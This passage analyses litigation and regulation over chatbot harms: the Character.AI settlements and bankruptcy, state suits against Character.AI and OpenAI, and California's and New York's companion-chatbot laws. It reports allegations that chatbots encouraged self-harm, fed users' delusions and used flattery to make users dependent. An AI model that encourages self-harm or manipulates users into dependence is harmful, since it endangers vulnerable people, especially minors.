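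A family that has not settled is now in a weak position. Character Technologies is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, which normally means that nobody can sue the buyer for what the old company did, so the family would have to claim a share of the sale money instead. Bankruptcy judges cannot try claims for injury or wrongful death, so a jury in an ordinary federal court could in theory hear a disputed claim. But few lawyers would pay for a long trial to win part of a fund this small. A suit against Google or the founders, who are not bankrupt, would make more sense.

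### OpenAI and Google as defendants

OpenAI and Google can both afford to wait for a ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Koebler argues that Character.AI's running costs were typical of AI companies, and that the survivors differ mainly in that they have repeatedly raised new money or, in Google's case, can fall back on advertising revenue. A rich company still has reason to fear a large verdict, because it has enough money to be made to pay all of it. But it will also still be in business to benefit from a favorable rule, which is the main condition for the strategy Galanter described.

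OpenAI faces more than seventy private suits, so an early ruling could help or hurt it well beyond the case that produces it. In the invented example, a company with 70 suits waiting would pay up to $30.5 million to avoid a trial it had a 40 per cent chance of losing, and nothing to avoid one it had a 10 per cent chance of losing. The real effect is bound to be smaller because the suits are so varied. A verdict for the parents of a suicidal teenager would give lawyers little help in estimating what a pastor with a blood clot could recover. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product, however, would matter to nearly all the suits.

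In six of the first eight coordinated cases against OpenAI, the user was an adult. OpenAI can argue that an adult chose how to use the service, and it may expect a jury to be receptive. It can't rely on this argument in all six, because several of the plaintiffs say ChatGPT fed delusions that left them unable to judge what they were reading. But none of the five Character.AI cases involved an adult user, so the company had no easier case to try first.

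ChatGPT's general usefulness helps OpenAI with jurors but exposes it to more kinds of lawsuits. Jurors who use ChatGPT at work will see its benefits more easily than those of an app for talking to fictional characters, and they may resist a theory of liability that would make it less useful to them. A program that answers questions about everything can be blamed for almost any kind of harm, and OpenAI has to defend itself over shootings and medical advice as well as suicide. It could not end its exposure with a single deal, as Character.AI tried to do, because the next suit may concern a harm no earlier plaintiff alleged.

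Google's position depends on whose chatbot is at issue. In the suits over Character.AI, it faced the awkward history of its 2024 deal with the company and had little to protect because it did not run the app. In the San Jose suit over a son's suicide, it is arguing for a limit on product liability that would protect its own chatbots. Google is also used to settling some suits while fighting others, as its defence of YouTube in Los Angeles showed.

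OpenAI has a choice that Character.AI lacked because the cases against it vary more. It could pay the families of teenagers and seek rulings in the Florida State University suits, where a gunman's crime intervened between the use of ChatGPT and the deaths. OpenAI has less choice in California, because the judge overseeing coordinated cases usually has a large say in which one goes to trial first. Even so, Judge Schulman could not stop OpenAI from settling the case he picked.

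## Whether state suits and new statutes supply the missing rules

A chatbot company that settles with every family suing it can still be sued by states, which are not parties to those settlements. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, the day after the Florida parties filed notice of their settlement. Florida and eight other states have since sued OpenAI. None of these suits is known to have produced a ruling on whether a company broke the law. For now, the only new binding rules come from statutes in California and New York, which cover a fairly small part of the families' complaints.

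### What a state has to prove

In a product liability suit, the people a product has injured, or their families, sue the company. They must prove that a defect caused the injury, and they receive damages if they win. In a consumer-protection suit, a state attorney general sues under a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and usually has to show that the company misled the public about something that mattered to consumers. The state can often win without proving why any particular child died, which would have been the hardest part of Garcia's case. The court can then order the company to change its practices, pay a penalty for each violation and give up money it made. Penalties normally go to the state, though some customers may get refunds.

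Kentucky law allows penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, so the total can be large when a product has millions of users. If Character.AI's 2.1 million accounts held by American minors were distributed in proportion to state population, about 28,000 would be in Kentucky. A court that counted one violation per account could impose about $56 million, which is more than the company expects to raise by selling its assets. Lawyers would certainly dispute the counting, and a judge could choose a much lower figure.

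A deception claim also avoids much of the argument over free speech because it concerns what the company told parents about the app, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Section 230 is little help because the company wrote its advertisements itself. The state may still need to show a jury the chatbots' messages, but only as evidence that the company's promise of safety was false.

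But a company could comply by promising less. An app with an honest warning and no safety claims would be hard to attack as deceptive, however badly it was designed. States therefore tend to allege unfairness as well. Kentucky alleges a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. This standard is close to the risk-benefit test for a defective design, so a ruling on it could supply some of the legal rules that the Character.AI settlement prevented.

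### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued the company and its two founders, but not Google, in state court. Two of his five counts allege violations of Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, one for misleading the public about the app's safety and the other for unfairly collecting and exploiting children's data. The other three concern a data-protection law that took effect a week before he sued, other privacy protections, and unjust enrichment. None is a product liability claim, although the complaint calls the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous". Coleman wants penalties, restitution, the profits from the alleged violations, and a permanent order against further violations. A company that broke such an order could owe up to $25,000 each time.

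Character.AI said it was reviewing the allegations and had gone "much further than the law requires" to protect minors, according to LegalReader.

Coleman at first blacked out many of his specific allegations. On 7 October he filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The unredacted complaint contains exchanges from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm, and an email telling the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned against a user. According to the complaint, the help centre replied with an automated message. Horwitz cautions that the circumstances behind the chats are unclear. If investigators typed the prompts to test the app, the exchanges would still be evidence about its safety, but they would provide little evidence of harm to real children.

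Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy five days later. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from suing to enforce its consumer laws, but it does stop the state from collecting a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky's claims against Shazeer and De Freitas, who are not bankrupt, may now matter more to the state than its claim against their former company. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

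Four months after Coleman sued, lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm that defends companies in such investigations, called his complaint "a template for nationwide state enforcement" in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). They noted that the private firm representing Kentucky had played a leading part in the opioid and social media litigation. More state suits followed, as they expected, but the next nine were against OpenAI.

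### The state suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence and two under product liability law. The Florida Attorney General asserts authority to bring common-law claims in the public interest as well as claims under the consumer statute. OpenAI may well object that the state itself has not suffered the kind of injury product liability law compensates.

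If the product claims in Florida's suit survive, they could resolve more legal questions than Garcia's federal case would have, because the suit is in state court and an appeal could eventually reach the Florida Supreme Court.

Florida asked for civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary injunction, which, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. No decision on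 that request was publicly known in early December.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight complaints shared lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT was safe, especially to parents. Their examples include OpenAI's rating of its app for ages 12 or 13 and over, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it did not keep. They also object to flattery and imitated emotion in some models, which they regard as ways of making users dependent. A second group of claims concerns children's data.

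*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer newsletter article, explains that these are not primarily product liability suits. They are modeled on New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a judge has since added $567 million in relief to the jury's penalty. The eight states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and court orders barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. The last request has little to do with what OpenAI told parents, and a judge may doubt that a consumer statute authorizes such an order.

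OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding to them. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and stricter safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, "not just one company". That argument serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it is fair about court orders, because an order against OpenAI would not bind any other chatbot maker.

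The state suits are also unlikely to produce a single rule, because nine courts will apply nine states' laws and may disagree. Meta settled its case with the states mid-trial, and OpenAI could do the same. The terms would probably at least become public, as Meta's did.

### The states in the bankruptcy court

On the day the eight states sued OpenAI, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in Character Technologies' bankruptcy. In it, they warned potential buyers of unresolved safety and privacy problems and reserved the right to object or sue later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) stresses that the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection.

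The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) confirms that several of these states had begun investigating after Garcia sued. They told the court that they had negotiated with the company over possible violations but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt. Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board had also taken action over a Character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

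The states wanted any buyer to accept a list of conditions, including:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user types in;
- restrictions on minors' open-ended chats;
- the removal of Characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- safeguards for users in crisis;
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

Much of this overlaps with the safer design Garcia described in her complaint two years earlier. But the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders included none of the states' nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

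The states then formally objected to the bidding rules on 23 October and to the proposed sale to Smirks and Pangs on 20 November. By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They complained that the deal did not require the buyer to keep the app's existing privacy promises or to erase chats when users asked, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered an independent privacy review after the states' October warning.

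The terms of the winning bid exclude under-18s' accounts, probably as a concession to the states. But the exclusion can protect only children the company has identified, and the states think it recorded many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said adults' information was moving with the app so they could keep their chat histories.

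A harder problem is that the buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting children's chats does not remove what a model learned from them, and that the judge should pause the sale until the company shows how it trained its models. The states cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, made companies destroy such models. In 2022, it made WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy models built with data from children under 13. Garcia had asked for the same remedy, which has more precedent in regulators' orders than in jury verdicts.

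Even if the judge adopted every condition at the hearing in December, the result would be a rule for one buyer of one app.

### California's and New York's statutes

Legislators can write rules for every company at once. California's Senate Bill 243 and New York's AI companion law both apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. The table gives their main terms as enacted.

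| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | Reasonable efforts to detect such messages and refer the user to crisis services |
| Saying that the chatbot is not human | Where a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation |
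| Extra duties for known minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break; reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against urging the child into sexual conduct | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day in penalties |

Both laws settle questions that Garcia would have had to argue from general principles. A company covered by California's law can't argue that it owes no duty to a suicidal user, though a family still has to prove that the violation caused the injury. Where no statute gives a right to sue, a violation may still help prove negligence. Companies will cite compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which may persuade juries even though it doesn't usually settle the matter.

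The duties are narrow. Neither law bars a 14-year-old from using a companion app, and neither seems to prohibit the kind of romantic role-play Sewell had with the Daenerys Character. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) criticises both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, when people often reveal distress indirectly and gradually.

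Their experiment suggests how much this could matter. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, and defined a good response to each. They gave six AI models the same five warning signs, either in one message or spread across an everyday conversation. Four of the models met the standard in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were spread out. The two Claude models met it in 59 to 87 per cent with the signs spread out. These were general-purpose assistants, and the study did not test compliance with either law. Still, a company could probably satisfy both statutes with a detector that recognises plain statements but misses most of the warning signs in these conversations.

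Whether the laws cover ChatGPT is debatable. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, and its exceptions include bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Many people use ChatGPT for companionship, so the definition probably fits, but OpenAI could argue that it sells a tool for work and study.

### Federal bills

Congress could replace all of this with a national rule. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law for defective design and failure to warn. It would answer the main question that Judge Conway did not fully resolve, though courts would still have to decide how the First Amendment limits such claims. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced on 28 October 2025, would ban AI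 companions for minors and require age checks. Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026.

Other federal proposals would weaken state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea returned, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November to oppose it. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. The order also told officials to propose a national standard to Congress but exempted child-safety laws from it, so the companion chatbot laws may not be the order's main targets. The lawyer Lena Kempe argued in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) that judges would keep setting standards for AI design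 regardless of federal policy. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong wanted states to keep making rules to fill "the inexcusable federal vacuum".

No moratorium on state AI laws is known to have passed by December 2026. A broad one might void California's companion chatbot law but leave intact suits under consumer statutes and product liability law, which apply to every industry. Families in California would then be in roughly the position Garcia was in.

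### What changed the app

In Kentucky's complaint, Coleman recounts the history of Character.AI's safety measures to show that they were inadequate. On 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued, the company announced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases. Three days after the Texas families sued that December, it said it would limit minors to Characters that its staff had reviewed. In March 2025 it let parents see how long their children spent on the app and which Characters they talked to, but not what they said. A child could avoid this monitoring by changing the email address on the account.

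The first two dates are so close to those of the lawsuits that the suits probably influenced at least the timing. But the company is unlikely to have built the pop-up in a day, so it either expected Garcia's suit or was already working on the change.

The ban on open-ended chat is harder to attribute. The company announced it on 29 October 2025, to take effect by 25 November, more than a month before the settlement notices. The settlement did not cause the ban, although talks may already have been under way and the ban could have made a deal easier. In August, forty-four attorneys general had written to AI companies about sexualised chats with minors. In September, Bergman's firm filed three suits and the FTC opened its inquiry. California's governor signed Senate Bill 243 on 13 October, and the GUARD Act reached the Senate the day before the announcement. The company itself mentioned news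 reports and questions from regulators.

No law at the time required the ban, and California's new statute would not require it either. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress told Bloomberg Government that the ban resembled self-regulation in the film and video-game industries, but she also expected other companies to follow because of government investigations and the public outcry over the lawsuits. Bergman was more positive about the ban than Jain or Garcia, saying he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation. Jain objected that the ban did nothing to change the incentives behind the design, which could also harm adults.

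The lawsuits probably started a process that regulators then made more urgent. Garcia's case led several states to investigate, and the company gave up a valuable group of users only after suits, investigations and bills had accumulated. Court-ordered damages alone seem unlikely to have had the same effect so quickly.

The ban also shows why a voluntary change is a poor substitute for a rule. Kentucky alleges that children could get around it by entering a false birthdate, and that a feature called Stories still showed them romantic and violent scenes between Characters. The states told the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse the restriction at any time. Smirks and Pangs has said it is committed to high safety standards, but that statement does not legally require it to keep the ban.

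### Regulators or juries

Statutes have advantages over verdicts. They can apply before a child dies and to companies that nobody has sued, and legislators can consider the users chatbots help as well as those they harm. That should appeal to McGinnis, who doubts that courts can weigh such things. But legislators may write rules that are easy to satisfy, as the two companion laws partly are. State suits depend on attorneys general, who are politicians with limited budgets. Only eight states sued in October, seven of them through Republican attorneys general, whereas 42 joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. A family can sue whether or not its attorney general is interested.

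Kentucky's unredacted complaint made public an email to the company's help centre that no private trial had revealed. It is a counterexample to the argument, often made by defenders of private suits, that only damages claims bring out companies' documents. States can demand records before they sue, and they have less reason than a grieving family to accept money for silence. However, the states were slow to start. Garcia sued nearly fifteen months before Kentucky did, and Kentucky's complaint draws on her case and uses the same remark by Shazeer about launching quickly.

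The argument from compensation is stronger. Under Kentucky's claims, a court could impose penalties and order the company to refund subscription fees and protect children in future, but it would not compensate Sewell Setzer's or Juliana Peralta's parents for their children's deaths. A family needs its own claim to get that compensation. California's law provides one for violations from January 2026, but New York's does not, so a bereaved New York family would still have to rely on negligence or product liability.
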